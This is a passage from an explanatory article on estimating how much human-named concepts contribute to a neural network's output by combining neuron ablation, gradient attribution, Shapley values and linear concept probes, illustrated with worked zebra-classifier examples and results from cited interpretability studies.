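# Estimating concept importance in neural networks from neuron perturbation and concept classifiers

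## What concept importance is and how neurons and classifiers are combined to estimate it

Concept importance measures how much a property that people can name, such as "striped" in a photograph or "plural" in a sentence, contributes to the output of a trained neural network. Researchers estimate it to learn whether an image classifier that recognises zebras relies on the stripes or on the grass behind the animal, or whether a model that reads X-rays responds to disease or to a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves on its pictures. Because the numbers inside a network are not labelled with concepts, one family of methods combines two measurements. Researchers perturb individual neurons to find how much each one matters to the output, and they train separate classifiers to recognise each concept from the same neurons.

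### Neurons, layers and concepts

A neural network computes its output through a series of layers, each of which turns the list of numbers from the previous layer into a new list. Each position in such a list is a neuron, or unit, and its value for a given input is its activation. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, use "neuron" for a single output dimension of any component of the network. In the base version of BERT, a widely used language model, the output of one layer has 768 neurons. In a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image, each filter produces a map of numbers, one for every location, and researchers usually count the whole map (a channel) as one neuron. A classifier computes one score per class, called a logit, and a final function then turns these scores into probabilities.

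"Concept" is harder to define. Sajjad and colleagues loosely define a concept in language as a group of words that share a linguistic property, such as words ending in "ed", gerunds or names of cities. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) and *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) define a concept more generally, for both images and text, as a function that assigns every input a number between 0 and 1. For the concept "striped", a striped image gets 1, a plain one gets 0, and values in between express a degree or a probability. This definition does not depend on the network under study. The values come from human annotators or from a second model that matches images with text.

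A concept classifier, or probe, links a network's activations to concepts. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) defines a probe as a supervised model that learns the best mapping between a system's activations and a set of features defined independently of that system. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2022) distinguishes the original network, which maps an input to an output, from the probe, which maps one layer's activations to a property. The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each neuron's activation by a weight, adds the products, and classifies the concept as present if the sum is high enough. The network's weights stay fixed while the probe is trained on concept labels, and the training doesn't use the network's predictions.

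### Presence, encoding and use

A concept is important to a network if the network's output depends on it. This is different from the concept being present in the input or encoded in a layer. Kůr and colleagues split a network into a lower part h, which turns the input x into a layer's activations, and an upper part g, which turns those activations into the output. Presence is the value c(x) of the concept function. A layer encodes the concept if some classifier e can recover that value from the activations, so that e(h(x)) is close to c(x). Neither definition involves g, which determines whether the information affects the output. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) similarly notes that knowing what information is where "doesn't tell you what is being done with that information".

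Neural networks keep information they do not need, so a successful probe does not show that the network uses what the probe reads. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence models to decide whether one sentence follows from another, on a dataset in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They then trained a probe to read tense from the resulting sentence representations. For one of their models, a recurrent network that averages its hidden states, the probe was right 82.8% of the time, against 82.9% for the same architecture trained on an equal amount of ordinary data and 50% for guessing. Much of the information came from pretrained word vectors. In a separate comparison on the full dataset, starting the same architecture from random vectors cut the probe's accuracy on tense from 82.5% to 61.4%. These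 models are old and small, but one clear case is enough to refute the inference that if a probe can read something, the task required it.

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, found a similar gap in individual neurons of multilingual BERT. They used several methods to rank the 768 neurons of a layer by their importance for a grammatical attribute, then shifted the top-ranked neurons towards their typical values for a different attribute label. A shift succeeded if the predicted word kept its stem and changed only the attribute, as when "sleeps" becomes "slept". The ranking from a probe that assumes normally distributed activations was the best for reading an attribute from a few neurons, but it did poorly at changing predictions. For English tense in layer 2, its success rate levelled off at 26% after 150 neurons. A ranking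 by the weights of a linear probe reached 39% with 60 neurons, and a ranking by differences in average activation, which needs no probe, reached 38% with 30. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that encoded and used information overlap but are not the same. The linear probe's result is mildly encouraging for methods that rely on classifier weights, though it concerns grammatical attributes in one kind of model.

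A neuron's response to a concept is also a poor guide to importance. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports that removing a single neuron usually has little impact on a classifier's accuracy, and that a neuron's selectivity for one class does not correlate strongly with the damage caused by removing it. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) explains that a strongly active neuron may have no effect because later weights cancel its signal or do not pass it on.

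*Cause and Effect* (2021) argues that a concept cannot influence the prediction through a layer if the upper part of the network cannot detect it there. Its method gives the concept classifier the same structure as the upper part of the network, so the classifier's failure to learn a concept is evidence that the network could not detect it either. A failed linear probe is weaker evidence, because the layers above may combine neurons in ways that a weighted sum cannot.

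Estimating a concept's importance requires making a change and observing its effect on the output. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) defines importance as the sensitivity of the output to a change in concept space. The paper gives a practical reason for measuring it, which is that people who see a list of detected concepts tend to pick the ones they expected, whether or not the network uses them.

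### One input or many

An importance score can be local, describing a single prediction, or global, describing the network's behaviour over many inputs. *MACE* (2020), an explanation method for image classifiers, produces local scores. For a given class, it assigns each concept in an image a positive or negative score, and a sigmoid function converts the sum of these scores into a probability. A positive score means the concept raised the probability.

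*Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) presents a global importance score, computed over a test set. The score is the network's loss after switching the values of one concept, divided by the original loss, so a ratio near 1 means the concept does not contribute. In a network that classifies scenes, "airplane" scored near 1 for the class "bedroom" and much higher for "airfield". The same concept in the same layer can therefore matter for one output and not for another, so a score means little unless the output is specified.

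Averaging local scores can give a misleading global score. Suppose a concept adds 2 to the logit on half of the images and subtracts 2 on the other half. Its average contribution is zero, although it affects every prediction. *COCKATIEL* (2023), a method for text classifiers, avoids this cancellation by randomly perturbing each concept and measuring the variance of the output. Perturbing an unused concept barely changes the output, so its variance is low.

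### Two lines of research

Neuron ablation, which means removing a neuron to see its effect, goes back to the 1980s. In *Skeletonization* (1988), Mozer and Smolensky looked for the units most critical to a network's performance, partly to understand the network and partly to remove the less critical ones. Reed and Marks, in *Neural Smithing* (1999), define a unit's relevance as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it. Methods for labelling neurons came later. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) reviews one of them, Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues published in 2017. It compares the image regions where a channel is highly active with regions labelled with a concept such as "head", and assigns the concept to the channel if the overlap is large enough. Classifiers on hidden layers developed separately. Neuroscientists were already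 decoding task information from patterns of brain activity when Alain and Bengio introduced the linear classifier probe in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) to study intermediate layers. TCAV, introduced by Kim and colleagues in 2018, connected such classifiers to the network's output. It takes the direction perpendicular to a linear classifier's boundary and tests whether a small step in that direction raises the score of a class.

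Probing and attribution are complementary, as Sajjad and colleagues explain in their survey. Probing finds neurons that have learned a concept, but it does not show that those neurons matter to the prediction. Attribution methods find the neurons that matter by scoring their effect on a prediction, without identifying what they have learned. Sajjad and colleagues suggest supplementing attribution with a method that links the important neurons to concepts.

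### The procedure in three steps

A direct way to combine them runs as follows, for one layer, one input and one chosen output.

1. Obtain a relevance r_i for each neuron i. Replace the neuron's activation with an uninformative value, run the rest of the network as usual, and record how far the output falls.
2. Train a classifier for each concept c on the layer's activations, and derive from the classifiers a share m_ci, the fraction of neuron i that belongs to concept c.
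3. Add up the shared relevances: I_c = Σ_i m_ci r_i.

*Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) scores a concept with a sum of the same form. The share here is the fraction of a neuron's activation that the concept accounts for, and it comes from splitting the activations into components rather than from a classifier. *CE-FAM* (Kuroki and Yamasaki, 2025) combines perturbation with a concept predictor in a different way. It trains the predictor on an image classifier's channels and uses the predictor's gradients to find the channels on which each concept most depends. It then masks those channels cumulatively, one after another, and measures the drop in the class score. Because this measures the channels' combined effect, it doesn't need to sum separate relevances. In language models, *NEAT* (2025) uses perturbation to link neurons to concepts.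 It averages last-layer representations of example texts into a concept vector, then turns neurons off to see which ones matter for that concept.

Suppose a layer has three neurons, whose activations on a photograph of a zebra are 2, 1 and 3. The logit for "zebra" is their weighted sum, with output weights 1.5, −1 and 0.5, so it equals 3 − 1 + 1.5 = 3.5. A neuron's relevance is the amount the logit falls when that neuron is set to zero. Setting the first neuron to zero lowers the logit to 0.5, so its relevance is 3. Without the second, the logit rises to 4.5, which gives a relevance of −1, and without the third it falls to 2, which gives 1.5.

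Two linear classifiers, one for "stripes" and one for "grass", determine each concept's share of a neuron. That share is the neuron's weight in the concept's classifier divided by the sum of its weights in both classifiers. The second neuron has a weight of 0.1 for stripes and 0.4 for grass, so one fifth of it goes to stripes and four fifths to grass.

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Total |
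|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 2 | 1 | 3 | |
| Output weight | 1.5 | −1 | 0.5 | |
| Relevance | 3 | −1 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Classifier weight, stripes | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 | |
| Classifier weight, grass | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | |
| Share, stripes | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | |
| Share, grass | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | |
| Contribution, stripes | 2.4 | −0.2 | 0.75 | 2.95 |
| Contribution, grass | 0.6 | −0.8 | 0.75 | 0.55 |

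Stripes receive 2.95 of the 3.5 points and grass receives 0.55. The figure for grass is low partly because the 0.8 it loses through the second neuron offsets part of the 1.35 it gains through the first and third.

### What the example takes for granted

If a network's output is a weighted sum of its neurons, the contributions found by removing neurons one at a time add up to the output. Kůr and colleagues prove a corresponding result for concepts. If the output is a weighted sum of concept components plus a constant, then removing a component, inserting it alone, and multiplying it by the output's gradient all give the same contribution, and the contributions plus the constant add up to the output. With a nonlinear function in between, the three rules may disagree, and the total may be wrong. For example, if the output is the larger of two neurons, both at 2, zeroing either one leaves the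 output at 2, so both neurons get a relevance of zero. The same difficulty arises in real networks. In most of their settings, Antverg and Belinkov could zero about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2 without affecting the output, but this alone doesn't show whether those neurons were unused or whether other neurons could compensate for them.

The example also assumes that classifier weights can be used to divide a neuron's relevance among concepts. In *HINT*, Wang, Lee and Qi (2022) train linear concept classifiers on the neurons of image networks. They warn that weights can serve as contribution scores only if the neurons are independent of one another, "which is generally not true". They use Shapley values instead, which measure what a neuron adds in combination with others. The shares in the example also don't depend on the input, so a concept can receive positive importance even when it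 is absent. If a second photograph has no stripes and produces activations of 1, 2 and 0, the relevances are 1.5, −2 and 0, and stripes still receive 0.8 × 1.5 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.8.

Finally, the normalisation builds in the unchecked assumption that "stripes" and "grass" together account for everything the three neurons do. Because each neuron's shares add up to 1, the concept scores must add up to the sum of the relevances, whatever the concepts are. If "grass" is removed from the list, every share for "stripes" becomes 1, and "stripes" receives the full 3.5. The total matches the logit as closely as before, but the score for "stripes" has risen by 0.55 with no change in the network or the photograph.

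## Measuring a neuron's relevance by perturbing it

The relevances in the zebra example came from setting one neuron at a time to zero. More generally, let a = (a_1, …, a_n) be the activations of a layer on one input, and let g again be the part of the network above that layer. The relevance of neuron i for the output g(a) is

r_i = g(a) − g(a with a_i replaced by v),

where v is a replacement value that the researcher chooses. A positive r_i means that the output was higher with the neuron's actual value than it would have been with v.

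Logits suit this definition better than probabilities. With two classes, the probability depends only on the difference between the two logits. If that difference is 7, lowering it by 2 takes the probability from 0.999 to 0.993. If the difference is 1, the same reduction takes the probability from 0.73 to 0.27. If relevance were measured in probabilities, a neuron would look almost irrelevant on the images that the network classifies most confidently.

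### Choosing the replacement value

*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, has no null value for a component's output. An ablation therefore has to replace the output with some number, and the common choices measure different things.

Replacing a neuron's output with zero measures what the neuron adds compared with being inactive. This makes sense in networks built with ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, because their neurons often output zero anyway. In other networks zero has no special status, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes it as an arbitrary value to the model.

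Replacing a neuron's activation with its mean over a dataset measures the effect of the neuron's deviation from that mean. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) uses the mean for convolutional filters because it stops information from flowing through a filter while preserving the average signal passed to the next layer.

Replacing a neuron's activation with its value on another input measures how much the neuron's change between the two inputs affects the output. Researchers call this resample ablation when they draw the other input at random. If they instead choose an input that differs in one respect, such as having a singular subject instead of a plural one, the result measures the neuron's relevance to that difference.

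Adding noise to a neuron's activation measures how much the output depends on the activation's exact value. Increases and decreases in the output tend to cancel when averaged, so we average the squared change instead. For small noise with variance σ², this average is roughly σ² times the squared gradient, so we can't tell from it whether the neuron raised or lowered the output.

The zebra example shows how much the answers can differ. Its three neurons had activations of 2, 1 and 3 and output weights of 1.5, −1 and 0.5. Suppose their mean activations over a dataset are 1.5, 1 and 1. The other input is the photograph without stripes, where their activations were 1, 2 and 0.

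| Replacement values | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero (0, 0, 0) | 3 | −1 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Mean (1.5, 1, 1) | 0.75 | 0 | 1 | 1.75 |
| Other photograph (1, 2, 0) | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 4 |

The second neuron counts against "zebra" in the first row, has no effect in the second and counts in favour of it in the third. Its weight is negative in all three, but it is less active on the zebra than on the other photograph, so it lowers the zebra's logit by less. Any concept score that uses these relevances therefore depends on the comparison used to compute them.

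A replacement value that the neuron never takes can produce a relevance unrelated to the network's normal operation. Suppose a neuron's activation a always lies between 5 and 6, and the output is a − 10·max(0, 4 − a). The second term is zero on every real input. At an activation of 5.5 the output is 5.5, and setting the neuron to zero lowers it to −40, for a relevance of 45.5. No replacement from the neuron's actual range could change the output by more than 0.5. The mean can also be a value the neuron never takes. For example, a neuron that is at 0 on half of the inputs and at 10 on the rest has a mean of 5. Even a value from a real input may be inconsistent with the activations of the other neurons in the layer, which are left unchanged.

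The choice between zero and mean ablation matters more in some networks than in others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the two in language models. For each grammatical phenomenon, it used 500 sentence pairs to select the top 1% of units, then measured the loss of accuracy on another 500 pairs when those units were ablated. For Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral, the losses under the two methods correlated at 0.988 or more, because the mean activations in these models were almost exactly zero. For GPT-2, whose means are often far from zero, the correlation was 0.541. Mean ablation of the selected units also lowered accuracy by only 7.88% on average, against 5.82% for random units, which is weak evidence that the selected units are special.

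*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) prefers replacing activations with values from a counterfactual input, because both zero and the mean can push activations outside their normal distribution. In its main comparison, ablating a domain's own neurons lowered accuracy in that domain more than ablating neurons tied to other domains, whichever of the three replacements was used. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026), which studies models that score answers by how much people would like them, used zero ablation because mean ablation gave more variable results. No single replacement is best for every network, and a ranking that holds under several of them is more trustworthy than one that depends on the choice.

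The choice of replacement value matters more when researchers replace most of the network at once. *Through the Looking Glass* kept only a circuit, a small set of components thought to produce a prediction, and replaced everything else. The prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros and in 3% with resampled values. Zeros did better because they also removed the components outside the circuit that had been working against the prediction.

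Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put the replacement values on one scale. They ran four language models (7 to 9 billion parameters) on pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed only in the attribute asserted. For a neuron that distinguishes the two, a dose of +1 is its actual value on the statement under study, −1 is its value on the opposite statement, and 0 is the midpoint. If m is the midpoint and Δ is the opposite value minus the actual value, a replacement v has the dose 2(m − v)/Δ.

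Suppose a neuron is at 6 on the true statement and at 4 on the false one. Setting it to zero is then a dose of −5, which pushes it five times as far from the midpoint as the actual false statement does. This exaggerates the signal for "false" instead of removing the neuron's information. The dataset mean usually lies near the midpoint, but not for every pair. With values of 5.1 and 4.9, a mean of 5.5 is a dose of +5, which exaggerates the signal for "true". The same kind of ablation can therefore vary greatly in strength from one input to another.

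Ablation also treats a neuron as a single unit, although a polysemantic neuron may serve different concepts at different activation levels. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) compared replacing all of a neuron's activations with the mean and replacing only those within a range linked to the target concept. For one class in a text-classification dataset, both methods cut accuracy on the target class by 1.000, the largest possible fall. Accuracy on the other classes fell by 0.766 when whole neurons were replaced and by 0.538 when only the ranges were. Some of the relevance that ablation assigns to a neuron therefore belongs to other concepts.

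### Cheaper substitutes for ablation

Exact ablation takes a separate run for every neuron. The image network Inception-v3 has 17,216 filters by Ghorbani and Zou's count, so measuring every filter's relevance for one photograph takes more than 17,000 partial runs. Gradient methods score all the neurons at once.

The simplest of them is **gradient times activation**. The gradient ∂g/∂a_i is the rate at which the output changes with neuron i. Multiplying it by the difference between the activation and its replacement value v gives the estimate (a_i − v)·∂g/∂a_i, which is the activation times the gradient when v = 0. The estimate matches the result of exact ablation if the output changes linearly as the neuron moves from a_i to v while the others stay fixed.

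Multiplying a neuron's activation by the output's gradient with respect to it can misestimate how much the output would fall if the neuron were set to zero, as in two examples adapted from *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018). If the output is min(a, 1) and the neuron's activation a is 2, the output has saturated, so the gradient and the estimate are both zero, but setting the neuron to zero would lower the output by 1. If the output is max(a − 1, 0) and a is 1.1, the gradient is 1 and the estimate is 1.1, but setting the neuron to zero would lower the output by only 0.1.

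**Integrated gradients** avoid both errors by measuring the gradient along a path instead of at one point. The researcher chooses a baseline value v_i for every neuron, moves the activations from the baseline to their actual values in small equal steps, averages the gradient for neuron i over the steps and multiplies it by a_i − v_i. In the limit of very small steps this is

IG_i = (a_i − v_i) ∫₀¹ ∂g/∂a_i (v + α(a − v)) dα.

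If only neuron i moves along the path, integrated gradients give exactly r_i, because the small changes add up to the whole change. But this requires a separate path for each neuron, so the usual version moves the whole layer together. The scores then add up to g(a) − g(v), but they are guaranteed to match the individual ablations only if the output is a sum of terms that each depend on one neuron. For the product a_1 × a_2, with both neurons at 1 and baselines of 0, ablating either neuron lowers the output from 1 to 0, while integrated gradients give each neuron a score of 0.5.

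**Conductance**, which Dhamdhere and colleagues introduced, starts the path at the input. It fades an image in from black and lets the hidden neurons take whatever values the network computes on the way. At each step it multiplies the change in a neuron's activation by the output's gradient for that neuron, and it adds up the products:

Cond_i = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂a_i)(da_i/dα) dα,

where F is the output of the whole network. In any one hidden layer, the conductances add up to the output for the image minus the output for the black image. Conductance equals ablation if the output is again a sum of separate terms and the replacement value is the neuron's activation on the black image. The hidden activations along this path are at least ones that the network really produces, though it produces them on half-faded images that may be unlike its training data.

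**Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP)**, published by Bach and colleagues in 2015, works backwards from the output score. A neuron j with relevance R_j divides it among the neurons below in proportion to what they contributed to its input. Neuron i contributes its activation times the connecting weight w_ij, so it receives

R_i = Σ_j (a_i w_ij / Σ_k a_k w_kj) R_j.

If there are no constant (bias) terms, each step preserves the total relevance, which Dhamdhere and colleagues cite as the layerwise conservation principle. In the zebra example, the first step gives the three neurons relevances of 3, −1 and 1.5. These match the zero ablation values because the logit is a weighted sum.

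One layer further down, a neuron's relevance can differ from the amount the logit falls when the neuron is zeroed. Suppose neuron 1 is a ReLU neuron that receives a contribution of 3 from neuron p and −1 from neuron q, and that p and q have no other connections. Neuron 1 has an activation of 2 and a relevance of 3, so p receives 3/2 of that relevance (4.5) and q receives −1/2 (−1.5). Zeroing q raises the logit by 1.5, as its relevance predicts. But zeroing p leaves neuron 1 with an input of −1, which the ReLU turns into 0, so the logit falls by 3 instead of 4.5.

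In ReLU networks without bias terms, this basic rule gives the same scores as gradient times activation. It is unstable when contributions nearly cancel. For example, contributions of 10 and −9.9 sum to an input of 0.1, so the rule multiplies the incoming relevance by 100 for one neuron and by −99 for the other. Variants of LRP add a small constant to the denominator or treat positive and negative contributions separately. Concept Relevance Propagation restricts the backward pass to neurons linked to a concept.

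| Method | Work for one input | When it equals exact ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × activation | One forward and one backward pass | The output is linear in the neuron between its value and zero |
| Integrated gradients on a layer | A backward pass for each step | The output is a sum of one-neuron terms |
| Conductance | A backward pass for each step, plus the changes in activation | The same, with activations on the baseline input as replacements |
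| Basic LRP | One forward and one backward pass | No bias terms, and no ReLU above switches on or off when the neuron goes to zero |

Dhamdhere and colleagues checked several measures against ablation on 100 ImageNet photographs. For each photograph and measure, they silenced the ten highest-scoring filters one at a time and recorded the drop in the predicted class's logit. The correlation with these drops was 0.92 for gradient times activation, 0.79 for conductance and 0.07 for activation alone, which confirms that a strong response is a poor guide to relevance. They caution that removing filters one at a time is much like taking a gradient, which favours gradient times activation. In a second test, they picked filters by average importance and trained small classifiers on them to tell five image classes apart. With five filters, conductance led to 68.9% accuracy and gradient times activation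 to 56.9%, averaged over four sets of classes. However, this test measures how well the filters predict a class, not whether the network relies on them.

In *NeurFlow*, Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025) compared integrated gradients with knockouts in two image networks, ResNet50 and GoogLeNet. They chose ten target neurons and, for each, silenced random sets of 1 to 50 neurons in the layer below. They measured how many of the 50 image patches that had most strongly activated the target were still among its top 50. For single neurons, the correlation between integrated gradients scores and this effect was above 0.6 in every layer and nearly perfect in some layers of ResNet50. It declined as the sets grew. Averaged over set sizes, integrated gradients correlated better with the knockouts than LRP did. These figures don't carry over directly to r_i, because the experiment measured changes in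 which patches most activate a hidden neuron rather than changes in a logit. Still, the decline with set size suggests that concept scores, which add up relevances over many neurons, may be less reliable than the relevances of single neurons.

### Redundant neurons

Even a perfect estimate of single ablation would fail for redundant neurons. If the output is again max(a_1, a_2), but both neurons are now at 1, each has a relevance of zero, although setting both to zero lowers the output by 1.

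Shapley values correct this by averaging each neuron's contribution over every order in which the neurons could be added to an empty network. If neuron 1 comes first, it raises the output from 0 to 1 and neuron 2 then adds nothing. If neuron 2 comes first, it adds 1 and neuron 1 adds nothing. Each neuron therefore gets a value of 0.5, and the two values add up to the output.

| Output, both neurons at 1 | Drop if one is zeroed | Drop if both are zeroed | Shapley value of each |
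|---|---|---|---|
| max(a_1, a_2) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| a_1 + a_2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| a_1 × a_2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

A neuron's Shapley value equals the effect of ablating it alone when the neurons act independently, as in the sum. The maximum and the product give the same Shapley values, even though either neuron is enough for the maximum and both are necessary for the product. A researcher also needs the single ablations to tell these two cases apart.

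Redundancy like this is common in trained networks. *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* (Amjad, Liu and Geiger, 2018) argued that ablating one neuron often has a negligible effect because most networks have far more parameters than they need. Amjad, Liu and Geiger instead used cumulative ablation, which ranks the neurons and silences them one after another without restoring any. Their networks were small, with two to four hidden layers, and they averaged results over 35 or 50 random initialisations.

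They ranked neurons partly by how much information each carried about the class. When they pooled the layers of a network trained on handwritten digits, removing the least informative neurons did more damage than removing neurons at random. Within a single layer of a ReLU network, though, more informative neurons tended to matter more. Single neurons also tended to carry more information about the class in deeper layers. Since a layer as a whole cannot contain more information about the class than the layer it is computed from, this suggests that neurons in deeper layers increasingly duplicate one another. If so, single ablation would understate relevance most in those layers, where researchers also usually look for high-level concepts.

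A similar problem appeared in graph neural networks, which process data such as molecules as nodes joined by edges. In *Global Concept-Based Interpretability for Graph Neural Networks via Neuron Analysis* (2022), Xuanyuan, Barbiero and colleagues report that erasing neurons was a poor way to rank their importance because so many were redundant, though they give no figures for the comparison. In a network that predicts whether a compound causes mutations, at least three neurons detected nitro groups in roughly the same way. Their alternative multiplies a neuron's activation by its weight to each class and takes the variance of these products. A neuron that raises all the class logits equally scores zero, and each of several duplicates can still score highly. The measure applies only to neurons that feed the logits directly, and it doesn't show whether the network would still work without a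 given duplicate.

Testing groups of neurons directly would show which groups are important, but there are too many to test. A layer of 768 neurons has 294,528 pairs and more than 10²² sets of ten. Sajjad and colleagues note that finding the important groups by ablating every combination is NP-hard, which means no known method solves it efficiently in general. Researchers approximate the search, for instance by clustering correlated neurons before ablating them.

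### Estimating Shapley values by sampling

Computing exact Shapley values requires the network's output for every subset of neurons, and 30 neurons have more than a billion subsets. Ghorbani and Zou estimate the values from random orderings of the neurons. They apply the Shapley formula to the network's performance, whereas Wang and colleagues apply it to a concept classifier.

1. Draw a random order of all the filters.
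2. Start with the full network and replace the filters with their means one after another in that order, measuring accuracy each time.
3. Assign to each filter the drop in accuracy that its own replacement caused.
4. Repeat with new orders and average the drops.

The average is unbiased, but halving its random error takes four times as many orders. Ghorbani and Zou reduce the computation in two ways. They stop going through an order once accuracy falls below a threshold, assuming that the remaining filters would add almost nothing to such a damaged network. They also keep a confidence interval for each filter and continue sampling only those whose interval includes the cut-off for the 100 most important. In a network with 2,976 filters, this second step reduced the samples needed from about 100,000 to under 10,000 for most filters, and the values correlated closely with those from full sampling.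 *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) still uses the same approach because the exact calculation requires too much computation.

On Inception-v3, removing the ten filters with the highest Shapley values lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing twenty lowered it to 8%. Removing twenty random filters had no effect. When filters were ranked by conductance instead, about twice as many had to be removed to bring accuracy down to chance. For the class "carousel", accuracy was 20% after removing the top ten filters by Shapley value and 64% after removing the top ten by conductance.

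These results are strong evidence that a few filters matter a great deal and that Shapley values can be used to identify them. They are weaker evidence that the values accurately measure how much each filter matters, because the test removes filters together and replaces them with their means, which is the same operation that defines the values. The values are also averaged over many subsets in which a large share of the filters is replaced. Such networks never occur in normal use, so the problem of unnatural replacement values is present here on a larger scale.

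### Later layers that compensate

Both neurons in the maximum are active from the start. In language models, later components may also change their contribution after an ablation and restore part of the lost output, which researchers call self-repair. Self-repair lowers r_i because the run with the replaced neuron includes the later components' response. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) lists reports of self-repair from 2023 and 2024.

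*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows how easily single ablation misses such components. It studied attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between words, in GPT-2 small as it completed sentences with the right person's name. Some heads are backups that take over when the main ones fail. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one in the intact model identified the backups with an AUC of 0.60 to 0.75 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), depending on the replacement value. Ranking them by their effect after the main heads were removed raised the AUC to between 0.94 and 0.97 for all four replacement values, including zero and the mean. Single ablation therefore failed mostly because it removed one head at a time.

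Later layers don't always compensate for a perturbation. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) skipped, repeated or swapped layers in models for tabular data. Performance sometimes dropped sharply and then recovered in the following layers, but in one model, TabPFN(2.5), it typically did not recover from interventions in early layers.

Ahmad and colleagues dispute the idea that compensating components switch on in response to damage. In each of their four models, one or two neurons carried more than half of the total effect on the true-or-false answer. They varied the dose of these core neurons' signal from +1 (intact) to −1 (reversed) and measured what 81 later components contributed. For 68 of them, the contribution reliably followed a straight line as the dose changed, and in 52 cases it rose as the core signal weakened. One neuron in Gemma contributed −2.1 to the margin between the right and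 wrong answers in the intact model, and its contribution rose to +3.9 as the core signal was removed and then reversed. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the contributions at intermediate doses fairly well, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model.

On this account, the later neurons were already opposing the core, and the ablation only removed what they opposed. The evidence comes from one preprint and one task with a single-word answer, and the 81 components came from a pool chosen for links to words about truth and falsity. These results don't rule out genuine backups elsewhere.

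The relevance r_i measures a neuron's total effect on the logit, including its effect through later neurons. Suppose a neuron with activation 1 adds 3 to the logit directly, while a later neuron copies its activation and subtracts 1. Ablating the first neuron lowers the logit by 2, which is its total effect. If the researcher holds the later neuron at its original value, the logit falls by 3, which is the direct effect. The total effect is the right quantity for predicting how the output would change, but it can understate the neuron's direct contribution to the logit.

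Recovery through retraining is different because it changes the network's weights. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) trained language models to find names of people, places and organisations in text. They ranked neurons by how differently each one responded to place names, set the weights of the top half to zero and retrained the models. In DistilBERT, a small model, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) fell from 0.937 to 0.034, then recovered to 0.915 after two passes through the training data. The concept reappeared in earlier layers, often in neurons that had previously responded to similar words. A neuron's high relevance therefore shows that the network depends on it with the present weights, but not whether the network could learn to do without it.

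Removing half of a model's neurons may do great damage whichever half is removed, so the fall in DistilBERT's score needs to be compared with the effect of random removal. Lo and colleagues report such a comparison for a second model, DistilGPT2. Removing the neurons ranked highest for place names lowered its score from 0.434 to 0.385, while removing the same number at random lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. In that model, the neurons that responded most distinctively to place names were not the ones the task most depended on.

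## Training classifiers that recognise a concept in a layer

To connect neuron relevances with concepts, researchers train a classifier for each concept on the activations of the same layer:

1. Collect inputs that show the concept (positives) and inputs that don't (negatives).
2. Run them all through the network and record the layer's activations.
3. Fit a classifier that separates the activations of the positives from those of the negatives.
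4. Measure its accuracy on new inputs.

Ribeiro, Leote and Leite (2025) explain in *On the Performance of Concept Probing* that the examples are the classifier's only definition of the concept. If the positive examples are photographs of birds with yellow bellies, the classifier learns "yellow belly" as whatever separates them from the negative examples. Researchers usually collect equal numbers of both, so random guessing is right half the time.

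Step 4 matters because a layer often has more neurons than the training set has examples. A linear classifier on 768 neurons can almost always fit any labelling of up to 769 examples. If a researcher labelled 400 sentences by tossing a coin, the classifier could get all 400 right and still be right only half the time on new sentences.

The new inputs must also differ enough from the training inputs to show that the classifier recognises the concept. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) trained classifiers to tell the sex of jaguars and polar bears from a network's activations, and tested them on one animal or one zoo left out of the training set. Otherwise, a classifier could identify an individual jaguar and give the sex it had learned for that animal in training.

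### The classifier as a vector

The standard choice is logistic regression, which estimates the probability that the concept is present as

p = σ(w · a + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here a is the list of activations, w contains one weight per neuron and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b to minimise the average of −log p over the positives and −log(1 − p) over the negatives.

In the zebra example, the "stripes" classifier had weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.3. Suppose its constant is −1.5. The zebra's activations of 2, 1 and 3 then give a score of 1.6 + 0.1 + 0.9 − 1.5 = 1.1 and a probability of 0.75. The photograph without stripes, with activations of 1, 2 and 0, gets a score of −0.5 and a probability of 0.38.

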